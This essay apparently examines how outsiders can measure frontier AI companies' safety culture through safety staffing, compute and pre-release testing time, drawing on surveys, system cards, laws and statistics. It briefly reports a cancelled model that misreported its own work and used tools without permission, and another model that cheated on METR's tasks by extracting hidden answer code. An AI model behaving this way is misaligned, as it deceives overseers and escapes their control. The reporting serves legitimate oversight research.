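OpenAI then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. In internal tests, researchers found that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

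OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the replacement model, is dated 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 in response to the failure of GPT-6.1, it had to fit both the repairs and the tests into those seven weeks, though it may have started earlier.

Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, but reports differ on what the company delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to a model's training. Delaying a release gives people more time to test a finished model, whereas delaying training gives the company time to prepare but may not lengthen the testing window.

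Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes several delays in his essay. The company paused the general release of new models until its misuse classifiers, which block harmful requests, were good enough. It also limited staff use of one model while it continued testing. Anthropic will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new model to train later ones, and it has given evaluators from METR and other organisations "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei said the decision to delay training did not result from any specific incident, which makes it stronger evidence of culture than a delay made only in response to one.

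The delay may have cost Anthropic less than it seems, though. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. The delay still postpones revenue, and one day's share price can move for many reasons. But if managers expect investors to welcome a delay, accepting one is weaker evidence of how much they would give up for safety. Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies.

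### Whether shorter testing is weaker testing

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times raises a serious objection to using testing time as a check at all. A company that automates its tests, runs them during training and releases small improvements often could test well in much less time than GPT-4 needed.

Automation lets developers do much more testing before release than people could do by hand in the same time. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks like those its staff give to models, and found about half as many serious signs of misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A person who spent ten minutes checking each task would need 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

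But a quick automated test can produce an unreliable number. METR (2026) had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final version, a version without safeguards and the model's written reasoning. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer.

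The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. More days with the same tests would not have helped much, because the tests needed repair, which takes skilled people and probably more than a few days.

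Testing during training also lets a company that finds a fault early change the training instead of patching the finished model. But later training could invalidate the test results. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly even in the last 20 business days before release. OpenAI's claim that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models therefore matters, and an outsider could check it by running the same tests on both versions. If the results differed only slightly, that would justify counting the earlier tests in full.

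In principle, a slightly better model should need fewer new tests than a much better one. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that basic access might be enough for minor updates. But a company can't simply assume that a step is small. GPT-6.1 came within weeks of GPT-6 and, judging by its number, was a minor update, yet it was more deceptive than its predecessor. However, OpenAI's internal tests caught the problem in those few weeks, which suggests that fast testing can work.

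Small declines can also add up if testers compare each version only with the one before. A model that refuses 2% fewer dangerous requests with each release would seem nearly unchanged every time, but after ten releases it would refuse about 18% fewer. Testers could catch this with little extra work by also comparing each new model with a fixed older one.

### Work that can't be hurried

Other parts of testing depend on people and can't be sped up by adding computers. To find out whether a model helps novices do something dangerous, researchers would ideally recruit novices, give the model to only some of them and watch both groups work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a quicker substitute. For GPT-5, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a version that refused nothing, and judged how much it would help an expert or a novice. Their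 judgments are useful, but they are weaker evidence about novices than a trial would be.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they don't have time to invent methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating expensive experiments. The review still took several weeks, and it led OpenAI to change how it tested the model.

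Repairs may be the biggest problem for a short schedule. If testers find something on day six of a seven-day window, the company can delay the launch, release the model anyway or fall back on an older version. If it repairs the model, the new version needs testing too. A testing window should therefore be long enough for at least one round of repairs. Problems also may not always show up early, since it took two months to find GPT-4's dangerous capabilities.

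Suppose a six-month testing programme has 120 days of tests that computers can run, followed by 60 days of human trials and repairs. If automation makes the computer tests twenty times faster, they take 6 days and the programme takes 66. Even if they took no time, the programme would still take 60 days. A company that finishes in a week has either left out most of the human work or done it before the final version existed.

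Some of the difference in testing time between companies will reflect competence rather than priorities, because preparation can shorten testing. OpenAI's team booked its human evaluators weeks before GPT-4o was ready, so they could start immediately. A developer that cares about safety might do this for every launch and have a shorter testing window than a disorganised rival that starts looking for volunteers after training ends.

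### Two launches compared

The number of days spent testing a model is an incomplete measure of pre-launch testing. In a hypothetical example, two companies have equally capable models and plan the same ten automated tests and one human trial, which takes 30 days.

| | Launch A | Launch B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window | 40 days | 10 days |
| Testers | 2 | 12 |
| Tester-days | 80 | 120 |
| Access | Public version, with safeguards on | Versions with and without safeguards, plus the model's reasoning |
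| Automated tests completed | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Human trial | Completed | Not started |

Launch A's testing window is four times as long, but Launch B's testers did 50% more work and had much better access. Access can matter more than the number of days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on Claude Fable 5, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because its safeguards blocked some test prompts and sent others to a weaker model. Launch A's testers might spend many of their 40 days measuring the filters and learn little about what the model could do if someone got past them.

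Launch B probably had the better tests overall. But its company has no direct evidence of whether the model helps beginners do harm, and hiring more testers would not have made it possible to run that trial within ten days. The missing trial may not matter much if the model's main danger is hacking. If the main danger is biological weapons, Launch A's slower and shallower testing may have produced the more important result.

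The number of testing days and the number of tests completed also reflect different aspects of a company's culture. Company A gave up 40 days of sales, while Company B gave up 10 and paid for more staff and more demanding access. Someone checking a culture score would want to record the testing window, tester-days, level of access and tests completed separately. A single index that multiplied them together wouldn't show that Company A had time for a human trial and Company B didn't.

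### Which clock culture should predict

Final-version testing best matches the idea of safety as a priority, because it measures how long a company keeps a finished product from its customers. The training-to-release gap also measures this delay, but a company might spend that time designing an app. A long testing window can add little delay if it begins with an early checkpoint while training continues.

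Counting only final-version testing, though, would penalize companies for fixing faults. A company that tests a nearly finished model for six weeks, finds a fault, repairs it and checks the new version for three days would get a score of three days. A fairer rule would count testing time from when testers receive the first version that the company would release if they found nothing wrong. For an external evaluator, this is the testing window with a stricter starting point. The rule requires the company to say which version the evaluator has, as OpenAI did when it gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

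The delay before internal use should have its own column. It should also be longer at companies with stronger safety cultures, since keeping a powerful model from its own engineers slows a company's research. It may be a better sign of culture than the delay before public release, because customers and investors don't notice it unless the company tells them. Few figures exist yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both described restrictions on internal use in 2026, but neither seems to have published the number of days.

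### When testing overruns the launch date

Managers decide how much testing time to plan before they know what they will have to give up for it. If the launch date arrives and the tests are unfinished or have found a fault, they must choose between delaying the launch and releasing the model anyway. Zohar and Luria argue that employees learn the most about priorities from conflicts like this, so a culture score should predict how a company handles them. Medicines approved just before a legal deadline had more safety problems later, which is another reason to look at what happens near a fixed date.

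Testing overruns are hard to use as the main measure because they are rare and depend on how much time was planned. A company that always allows three months may never have one, while a company that allows a week could have four in a year and postpone the launch three times. Those postponements would look responsible even though the company keeps allowing too little time. Outsiders also hear mostly about postponed launches, since companies don't announce that they released a model with its tests unfinished. Every launch has a planned testing length, so that is the better basis for a correlation, but the response to an overrun is stronger evidence about a particular company.

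OpenAI's record suggests that it has become more willing to give up a launch. In 2024, it planned to swap in an older version of GPT-4o if necessary to protect the launch date, and in 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1's launch. The change could reflect a better safety culture, a more dangerous model or more outside pressure. OpenAI announced the cancellation after a summer of incidents with AI agents and the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The same decision would be stronger evidence of a good safety culture if it had come in a year without such events.

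## What outsiders can observe, and how far to trust it

A frontier developer can look up how many people it employs, which computing jobs run on its chips and when each tester received a model. Outsiders have to piece this together from surveys, published reports, leaks and legal filings. The errors in each source depend on who controls it. Some sources also depend on how freely a company's staff can talk, which is part of safety culture.

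### Staff numbers in the Future of Life Institute's surveys

The Future of Life Institute sends a questionnaire to the companies it grades and publishes their answers. In one question, the institute asks how many full-time-equivalent technical staff work on each team that focuses mainly on safety research. It tells companies to count each person once and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. The question is well designed, but few companies answer it fully.

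| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teams, no number | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey | No answer | No answer |
| Meta | No survey | No survey | Teams, no number |
| xAI | 3 + 1 | No answer | No survey |
| Z.ai | "Confidential" | 20–30 | 10+ |

Only three of these 18 entries contain a number. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral returned no survey for any of the three editions.

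xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave the clearest answer in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 survey. It reported three engineers who worked on both safety research and product safeguards, and one person who worked only on product safety. It apparently left the question blank that winter and returned no survey in 2026. The Future of Life Institute then wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. The four people may have left, or xAI may simply have stopped telling anyone about them.

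Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, treated its number of safety staff as confidential in Summer 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 survey, it reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. (Post-training turns a raw model into a usable product, so not everyone who does it works on safety.) In 2026 it reported "10+" people at a single Safety Center that works on immediate product safety. Z.ai had changed what it counted, so the lower figure doesn't establish that it cut staff. For example, both answers would be accurate if 12 of an original 25 people had worked on product safety and all 25 had stayed in their jobs.

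OpenAI's 2026 answer lists eight subteams and projects but doesn't give the number of people in each. The list soon went out of date because OpenAI reorganised its safety teams again that July.

Companies have an incentive to name their safety teams without saying how many people work on them. A list of eight teams sounds impressive and doesn't let critics calculate what share of the workforce works on safety. xAI's answer was more useful than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but it also made xAI look worse.

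The Winter 2025 questionnaire had no question about compute. Adding one would take very little effort, and even a refusal to answer would be informative if every company got the same question. The question would need to specify a denominator and a period, or the answers would be as hard to compare as Z.ai's staff numbers.

### The longest access period

The surveys also ask for the longest time that any external evaluator had continuous access to the company's best model before release. Companies choose from five bands: less than one week, or more than one, two, three or five weeks. An answer of "more than two weeks" therefore means between two and three weeks.

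| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 2 weeks (o3) | Over 2 weeks (GPT-5) | Over 2 weeks (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | No survey | Over 3 weeks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Over 2 weeks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | No external testing (Grok 3) | Over 5 weeks (Grok 4) | No survey |
| Z.ai | Over 3 weeks (GLM-4 Plus) | Probably over 3 weeks (GLM-4.6) | No external testing (GLM-5) |
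| Anthropic | No survey | No answer | No answer |
| Meta | No survey | No survey | No answer |

The answer in Z.ai's Winter 2025 entry came from either Z.ai or Anthropic, but it is unclear which. Anthropic seems to have skipped the neighbouring questions about access. A company-by-company summary from the Future of Life Institute gives durations only for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

The longest testing period is a poor guide to the typical one. If a company gives five testers 3, 4, 5, 5 and 25 days, the longest period is 25 days but the median is 5. A company that wanted to look better could raise its longest period by giving one friendly organisation an early version and leaving everyone else's schedule unchanged.

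OpenAI's o3 is an example of how widely reported testing times can differ. The Financial Times reported that some testers had only days with the model, while OpenAI told the institute that the longest access was more than two weeks. Both can be true, but asking for the median access time or every tester's start date would have avoided the confusion.

OpenAI's answer for GPT-5 is harder to explain. METR reported having four weeks with the model, which belongs in the "more than three weeks" band, but OpenAI chose "more than two weeks". METR's access may not have been continuous, or OpenAI may have reused its earlier answer, since it chose the same band in all three surveys. If the answer was a mistake, it made OpenAI look worse, so survey errors don't always favor the company responding.

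xAI's answers have the opposite problem. It went from no external testing for Grok 3 to more than five weeks for Grok 4, the longest period in any of the three surveys, but did not name the testers. Nobody outside xAI can therefore ask them whether this is right. In the same edition, the Future of Life Institute recommended that xAI allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4. Duration is only one part of testing, so this isn't a contradiction, but someone who ranked companies by their longest access period would have put xAI first.

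In its answer about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind said that external partners started work before release, gave interim findings before launch and continued afterwards. The partners may have had more than three weeks of access before launch, but they finished at least some of their work too late to affect the launch.

### Mistakes and admissions

The Future of Life Institute says that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The published answers also contain accidental errors. In the 2026 edition, an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears twice, apparently once under OpenAI's name. That edition's questions on external testing still list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Anthropic pointed to its report on Claude Opus 4.7. An investigator should check which model each answer describes before recording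 it.

The answers that make a company look bad are probably the most reliable. In all three surveys, OpenAI said its external safety tests finished only after many teams inside the company had started using the model. OpenAI had little to gain by making this up. In 2026, Meta said its external tests came first. This more flattering answer may well be true, but Meta's word alone is weaker evidence for it.

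These answers are also some of the few public facts about the delay before internal use. They give the order of events but not the number of days between them. OpenAI's answer would be the same whether its outside testers finished one day or two months after its staff got the model.

### System cards and evaluators' reports

System cards contain much more detail than survey answers, and a company risks public embarrassment if a tester contradicts its card. But the company decides what the card includes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over which parts of evaluators' findings appear in its system cards, and Google DeepMind said much the same about its own reports.

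Evaluators can sometimes publish their own reports. OpenAI must approve pre-release results before evaluators publish them, but they can freely publish tests they run on the released model. OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. Anthropic also lets evaluators publish after it reviews and possibly redacts their findings. Some government institutes prefer to keep their full findings private, so a missing report doesn't always mean the company blocked it.

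A missing test doesn't always reflect the company's priorities. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate the model directly because it lacked capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. Scoring companies by the number of outside reports would have penalized OpenAI for METR's decision.

Money and future access could also influence what evaluators write. Google DeepMind pays its external testers, and OpenAI offers payment and free use of its models, though both say payment never depends on the results. An evaluator that wants early access to the next model still has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. This probably affects tone and emphasis more than dates. When METR says it had four weeks, it has no obvious reason to misstate the number, and OpenAI can correct it.

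System cards also omit many things. The institute's 2026 grading sheets have many "Not Mentioned" entries, and all nine companies got one for independent review of their own safety evaluations. A company that did the work but didn't publish it gets the same entry as one that never did it. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

### Anonymous sources and former staff

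Leaks provide information that companies would rarely publish, such as the refused requests for computing power behind the dispute over OpenAI's 20% promise. They show the direction of a problem better than its size, because even insiders may not know how the company calculates its figures.

The number of anonymous sources can give false confidence. Kahn had six and the Financial Times had eight, but outsiders can't tell whether the sources saw different rushed tests or the same one. Journalists also hear more from unhappy staff, since testers who had plenty of time have no reason to contact them. The Washington Post's story on GPT-4o was more informative than most because it included a preparedness team member who defended the tests as well as people who criticised them.

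Former employees can speak under their own names, which lets others judge their motives and what they could have known. But their knowledge goes out of date, and they may have left over a dispute. Many still own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to stay quiet, and some have a reason to speak out against it because they have joined a competitor.

Contracts can also discourage former employees from speaking about safety. The Future of Life Institute notes public disputes over OpenAI's former non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising a company after they leave, and equity-clawback clauses, which let the company take back shares it has given them. Someone bound by both could lose a lot of money by saying that safety tests were too short. The disputes led in June 2024 to a "Right to Warn" campaign for stronger whistleblower protection. According to the institute's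 Summer 2025 index, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after the press had revealed the restrictive terms.

OpenAI now says it uses non-disparagement clauses only when both sides agree not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses may still limit some public statements, but they allow reports within the company and to regulators. The confidentiality clauses are probably the bigger obstacle to outsiders learning about staffing, compute and testing time, because a former employee can now say that OpenAI neglects safety but could still get into trouble for publishing how many GPUs a safety team received.

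These changes make it hard to compare public criticism over time. If OpenAI had more public critics after mid-2024 than before, its culture may have worsened, or its former staff may have become freer to talk. It is also hard to compare companies. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her book isn't mainly about AI safety, but the penalty may discourage others at Meta from speaking publicly.

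The 2026 index rates how clearly each company says that such agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic and Google score 9 out of 10, OpenAI 7, and Meta and xAI 0. An investigator could use these ratings to judge how likely each company's former staff are to stay silent. The zeros are harder to interpret, because the institute also gives zero when it finds no information.

### Counting people from public profiles

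Outsiders can use professional networks such as LinkedIn to estimate safety headcount without asking the company. Employees write their own profiles, so a company can't easily inflate the total. Old profiles also show when people joined and left, which makes them especially useful for checking whether safety staff leave more often than other technical staff.

Job titles are the main difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", which doesn't show whether they work on safety. Other people have no profile, or forget to update it for a year after changing teams. Whether people put "safety" on their profiles may also depend on how fashionable the word is that year.

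A second list can help estimate how many safety staff the profiles miss. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose 60 people at a company mention safety on their profiles, 50 have recently written safety papers, and 20 are on both lists. The profiles then include 20 of the 50 authors, or 40%. If they include the same share of all safety staff, the company has 60 / 0.4 = 150 safety staff, although the two lists together name only 90.

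This method assumes that writing papers is unrelated to having an informative profile, which is unlikely, because people who publish probably also advertise their work more. If that raises the overlap from 20 to 30, the estimate falls to 100. The method also misses teams whose members do neither, such as people who test models for dangerous capabilities under strict confidentiality. It should give a rough lower limit for the number of safety staff, provided that most people on both lists work mainly on safety.

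### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish audited accounts and can be sued over false statements, so its filings should be more reliable than a survey answer or blog post. But the filings may not show how much it spends on safety research, because accounting rules require a total for research and development but no separate figure for safety.

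Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the obvious place to look for a figure on safety spending. The company filed it publicly on 26 October, nearly five months after announcing that it had given the regulator a confidential draft (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists his ten main takeaways, which include roughly $800 billion in compute commitments and $131 billion on hand, but no figure for safety spending. Mowshowitz pays close attention to AI risk and would probably have highlighted such a figure, so its omission suggests, but doesn't prove, that the filing has no separate line for it.

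Even a rough separate line for safety spending would be valuable. One percent of $800 billion is $8 billion, so a small difference in safety's share would fund a lot of research. Investors might also want to know the figure, since money spent on safety doesn't go directly into products.

Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic understates both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Companies usually have the opposite bias when they talk to the public or to AI safety organisations, because they want to look careful. When they talk to investors, they also want to look profitable. He takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. An investigator could compare what a company tells each audience.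 If it told safety experts that it uses 10% of its compute for safety and told investors 4%, the true figure would probably be somewhere in between.

Filings are less useful for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose AI work is part of much larger businesses. Alphabet's accounts cover search, advertising and cloud computing as well as DeepMind, so even a precise figure for Alphabet's research spending wouldn't be a useful denominator for calculating the share DeepMind spends on safety.

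### What the law adds

Recent laws require companies to disclose more, but mostly not their safety staffing, safety compute or pre-launch testing time. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers staffing, compute and time. Signatories agree that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of people, money and computing resources to those responsible for managing severe risks. These resources must be "appropriate" for the risks, but the code sets no minimum, so a company with five safety staff could argue that five is appropriate.

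The code is more specific about testing time. It says evaluation teams need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" (four weeks) as an example that is appropriate for most risks and methods. It separately requires adequate time for independent external evaluators. METR's access to GPT-5 just reached four weeks, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in survey answers in 2026 that they gave no external evaluator more than three weeks with their latest models. That alone doesn't breach the code, because the 20 days are only an example.

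Signatories also agree to promote a healthy risk culture. One of the code's examples is an anonymous survey finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns about severe risks. This is close to a safety climate survey. The Future of Life Institute describes something similar as best practice, with at least 70% of staff agreeing they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its 2026 evidence on reporting culture includes no such survey from any of the nine companies, though some may have run one and kept the results private.

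Much of what the code requires goes only to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most capable models. For each new model, a signatory has to describe the resources it gave its internal and external evaluators, including access, time, compute and staffing. The AI Office should therefore learn something about all three quantities, at least for testing. The office gets the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets only a summary of the results and safeguards, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

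Even the AI Office may not learn enough to compare companies. The duty to describe resources covers evaluation teams but not alignment researchers, who may make up much of a company's safety staff. The experts who led the drafting also worried about the Office's capacity and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The code applies only to companies that sign it, and in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to sign or consider signing.

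Three US states have also passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers. All three require large developers releasing a new frontier model to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved.

| Rule | What it adds on staffing, compute or testing time | Who sees it |
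|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Time, compute and staffing for evaluators | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California SB 53 | Extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | Public |
| New York RAISE Act | Extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | Public |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Public, with redactions to the audit report |

A company might satisfy the state rule on evaluators with a sentence such as "Two outside organisations tested this model before release." Readers couldn't tell from that sentence whether the organisations had two days or two months. Companies could easily volunteer each evaluator's start date, which would reveal little of commercial value.

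Illinois's audit requirement goes furthest. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's requirements for its own safety framework. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and payment can't depend on the result. The company has to provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

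How much these audits reveal about staffing and testing time will depend on what companies promise in their frameworks. An auditor can check a promise of four weeks of external testing by looking up the dates, but has much less to check if the company promises only "sufficient" testing. Companies may respond to the audits with vaguer promises, which would make the audits easier to pass and less informative. A score that rewarded specific promises could counteract this, though it should give more weight to whether a company kept them.

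### Why the gaps are not random

A company's willingness to disclose, and its staff's willingness to talk, probably depend on its culture. The companies an investigator can get data on are therefore probably not a fair sample, which makes missing data a bigger problem than if every company were equally likely to keep quiet.

Responses to the institute's surveys fit this suspicion. Five of the nine companies returned the 2026 survey, and they are the five with the highest grades. Their average score is 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the others. If responding had nothing to do with grades, there would be a 1 in 126 chance that the top five were the ones to respond. The split is less clear than it sounds, because Z.ai, the lowest-scoring respondent, is only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't respond. Still, the five respondents in Winter 2025 also had the five highest scores.

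Answering the survey improves a company's grade, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer. The index counts survey participation as an indicator, and several companies' whistleblowing scores rely on their survey answers. Between the last two editions, Meta started responding and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. Other things also changed, including two new indicators and Meta's more detailed safety framework, so it isn't clear how much the survey mattered. There was no such pattern in Summer 2025, when the three respondents ranked second, fourth and sixth out of seven, and Anthropic came first without responding.

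If an investigator compared the index with survey data on safety staff, most of the companies with the lowest grades would therefore be missing, and the other companies' grades would partly reflect their willingness to supply that data.

Leaks have the same weakness as incident counts, since they depend on how freely staff report problems. Suppose one company rushes 10 tests in a year and its staff feel free to speak, so 30% of those tests reach the press. Another rushes 40, but its staff are afraid of losing their jobs, so only 5% do. The press reports three rushed tests at the first company and two at the second, even though the second rushed four times as many.

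A good culture might also reduce leaks by dealing with problems internally, which is why the institute lists few public leaks as a sign of good practice. That is reasonable if staff trust the internal channels, but fear also keeps staff quiet. A staff survey on whether people can safely raise concerns would help distinguish trust from fear. Without one, an investigator shouldn't count leaks for or against a company.

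Public attention also biases the evidence. Much of the detailed evidence on staffing, compute and rushed tests concerns OpenAI, the best-known of these companies. Reporters look for stories there, former staff find an audience, and the company has published a good deal about its incidents. Mistral has the lowest grade in the 2026 index, yet the index lists no whistleblowing disputes or leaks there, which may only mean that fewer people have looked.

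When some companies don't report, an investigator can calculate how much their figures could change the result. Suppose five of nine companies report that an average of 6% of their technical staff work on safety, and the other four could plausibly have anywhere from 0% to 10%. The average for all nine then lies between 3.3% and 7.8%. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting 6% for the industry. The same method can test rankings. If a company's rank changes when a nonreporting company's figure varies within its plausible range, the data don't support that ranking.

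### Rating the three quantities

Outsiders can check testing windows against evaluators' own records. They can also check safety headcount against public profiles, though less reliably. For compute, a cloud provider may know how many chips a company rents, but it usually doesn't know which jobs were for safety.

The ratings below describe what outsiders can see now. If companies had to disclose when evaluators began testing, the ratings in the last column would quickly improve. Improving the compute ratings would require both an agreed definition of safety compute and an auditor with access to the company's records.

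| | Safety headcount | Safety compute share | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Poor: three numbers in three rounds of surveys | Very poor: leaks and an ambiguous promise | Fair: some evaluators publish how long they had |
| Precision | Low: ranges and round numbers | Very low: no agreed total or period | Good from evaluators, low from survey bands |
| Comparability | Low: companies count different teams | Very low: hardly any companies to compare | Fair: testers and model versions differ |
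| Ease of manipulation | High: a company can relabel jobs | Very high: a company can relabel computing jobs, and outsiders can't check | Moderate: a company can give one tester an early version |

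## How strong a test a handful of companies can give

With only nine companies, even a strong relation between safety culture and safety resources could easily look like chance. A positive correlation would therefore be weak evidence for a culture score, and a negative one would be about equally weak evidence against it. Investigators can still learn something if they measure each company well and commit to detailed predictions before they see the data.

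### Committing to a prediction

The prediction that careful companies should spend more on safety is too vague to be proved wrong. In *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Advance Hypothesis-Driven Scale Validation*, Austin, Crawley and colleagues (2025) complain that psychologists often correlate a new questionnaire with several others, then declare the results roughly as expected without having written down what they expected. They recommend predicting exact figures in advance. For one questionnaire on truthful communication, the developers predicted 32 correlations, including 0.58 with honesty, 0.10 with openness and −0.48 with a scale called Pervasive Bullshitting. In a sample of 525 people, these three correlations were 0.61, 0.00 and −0.45.

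Someone checking an AI culture score could commit to something like this:

| Part of the prediction | What the investigator writes down |
|---|---|
| Sign | Positive for all three quantities |
| Size | About 0.4 for testing window, 0.3 for safety headcount, 0.2 for safety compute share |
| Order | Testing window highest, compute share lowest |
| Time lag | Compute share one quarter after the score, testing window at the next launch, headcount two quarters after |
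| Result that counts against the score | The three correlations average below zero, or the score follows company size more closely than any of them |

The lags differ because managers can move chips within weeks but need months to hire people. Choosing the lags in advance matters more than getting them exactly right. An investigator who tries four lags for each of three quantities has 12 correlations to choose from. If the correlations were independent and the score measured nothing, there would still be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

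Austin and colleagues also found that ChatGPT and Gemini could predict such correlations about as accurately as experts. Using these models here would be awkward, because the companies under study built them and their training data includes press coverage of those companies.

*Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* offers a useful way to judge any of these tests, by how much the result could shift confidence in one interpretation of a score over its plausible rivals. It warns that researchers who revise their theory after each disappointing result can make almost any questionnaire look valid. Writing down in advance which result would count against the interpretation makes this harder.

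### Unreliable measurements hide real relations

Errors in a measurement usually make its correlations look weaker than they are. How much weaker depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences. If the errors are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the other quantity)

A good staff survey might have a reliability of 0.8, and a safety headcount pieced together from public profiles perhaps 0.4. If the true correlation between culture and headcount were 0.6, which is a generous assumption, the expected observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.34. Even if culture determined headcount perfectly, the expected observed correlation would be only 0.57.

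This formula also explains the predicted order. If culture has a true correlation of 0.6 with all three quantities, the observed correlation would be about 0.42 for testing windows, with a reliability of 0.6, and about 0.17 for compute shares, with a reliability of 0.1. Compute may well be the best sign of a company's priorities, but outsiders measure it so badly that it should show the weakest correlation. An auditor with access to the companies' records might predict the opposite order.

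Running the formula backwards corrects an observed correlation of 0.34 to about 0.6, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. With nine companies, the 95% interval around 0.34 runs from −0.42 to 0.82. Dividing both ends by 0.57 gives −0.74 to 1.45, though no correlation can exceed 1. Better measurement helps much more than this correction.

### What nine companies can show

Suppose the nine companies' scores in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had a correlation of 0.6 with some measure of safety staffing. The usual way to find the 95% interval is to convert the correlation to a scale on which sampling error is roughly normal, add and subtract the margin of error, and convert back:

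- 0.6 becomes ½ × ln(1.6 / 0.4) = 0.693.
- The margin is 1.96 / √(9 − 3) = 0.800.
- The limits are −0.107 and 1.493, which convert back to −0.11 and 0.90.

So a correlation that looks impressive could arise by chance even if there were no relation. To be significant at the 5% level, it must exceed 2.365 / √(2.365² + 7) = 0.67, where 2.365 is the critical t value for nine cases. With data on only the five companies that answered the institute's 2026 survey, the threshold rises to 0.88.

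Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning that if the relation exists, four studies in five would detect it. A correlation of 0.34 converts to 0.354 on the same scale. Detecting it with 80% power would take ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.354)² + 3, or about 66 independent companies, which is more than the number of frontier developers in the world.

| Correlation expected with unlimited data | Companies needed for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with nine | Chance of the wrong sign with nine |
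|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 6% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 194 | 8% | 31% |
| 0.34 | 66 | 14% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 40% | 4% |

Evidence from other industries suggested a correlation between 0.1 and 0.4, so the top three rows are the realistic ones. In all three, a study of nine companies would most likely find no statistically significant correlation even if the score were valid, so that result would not show that the score had failed.

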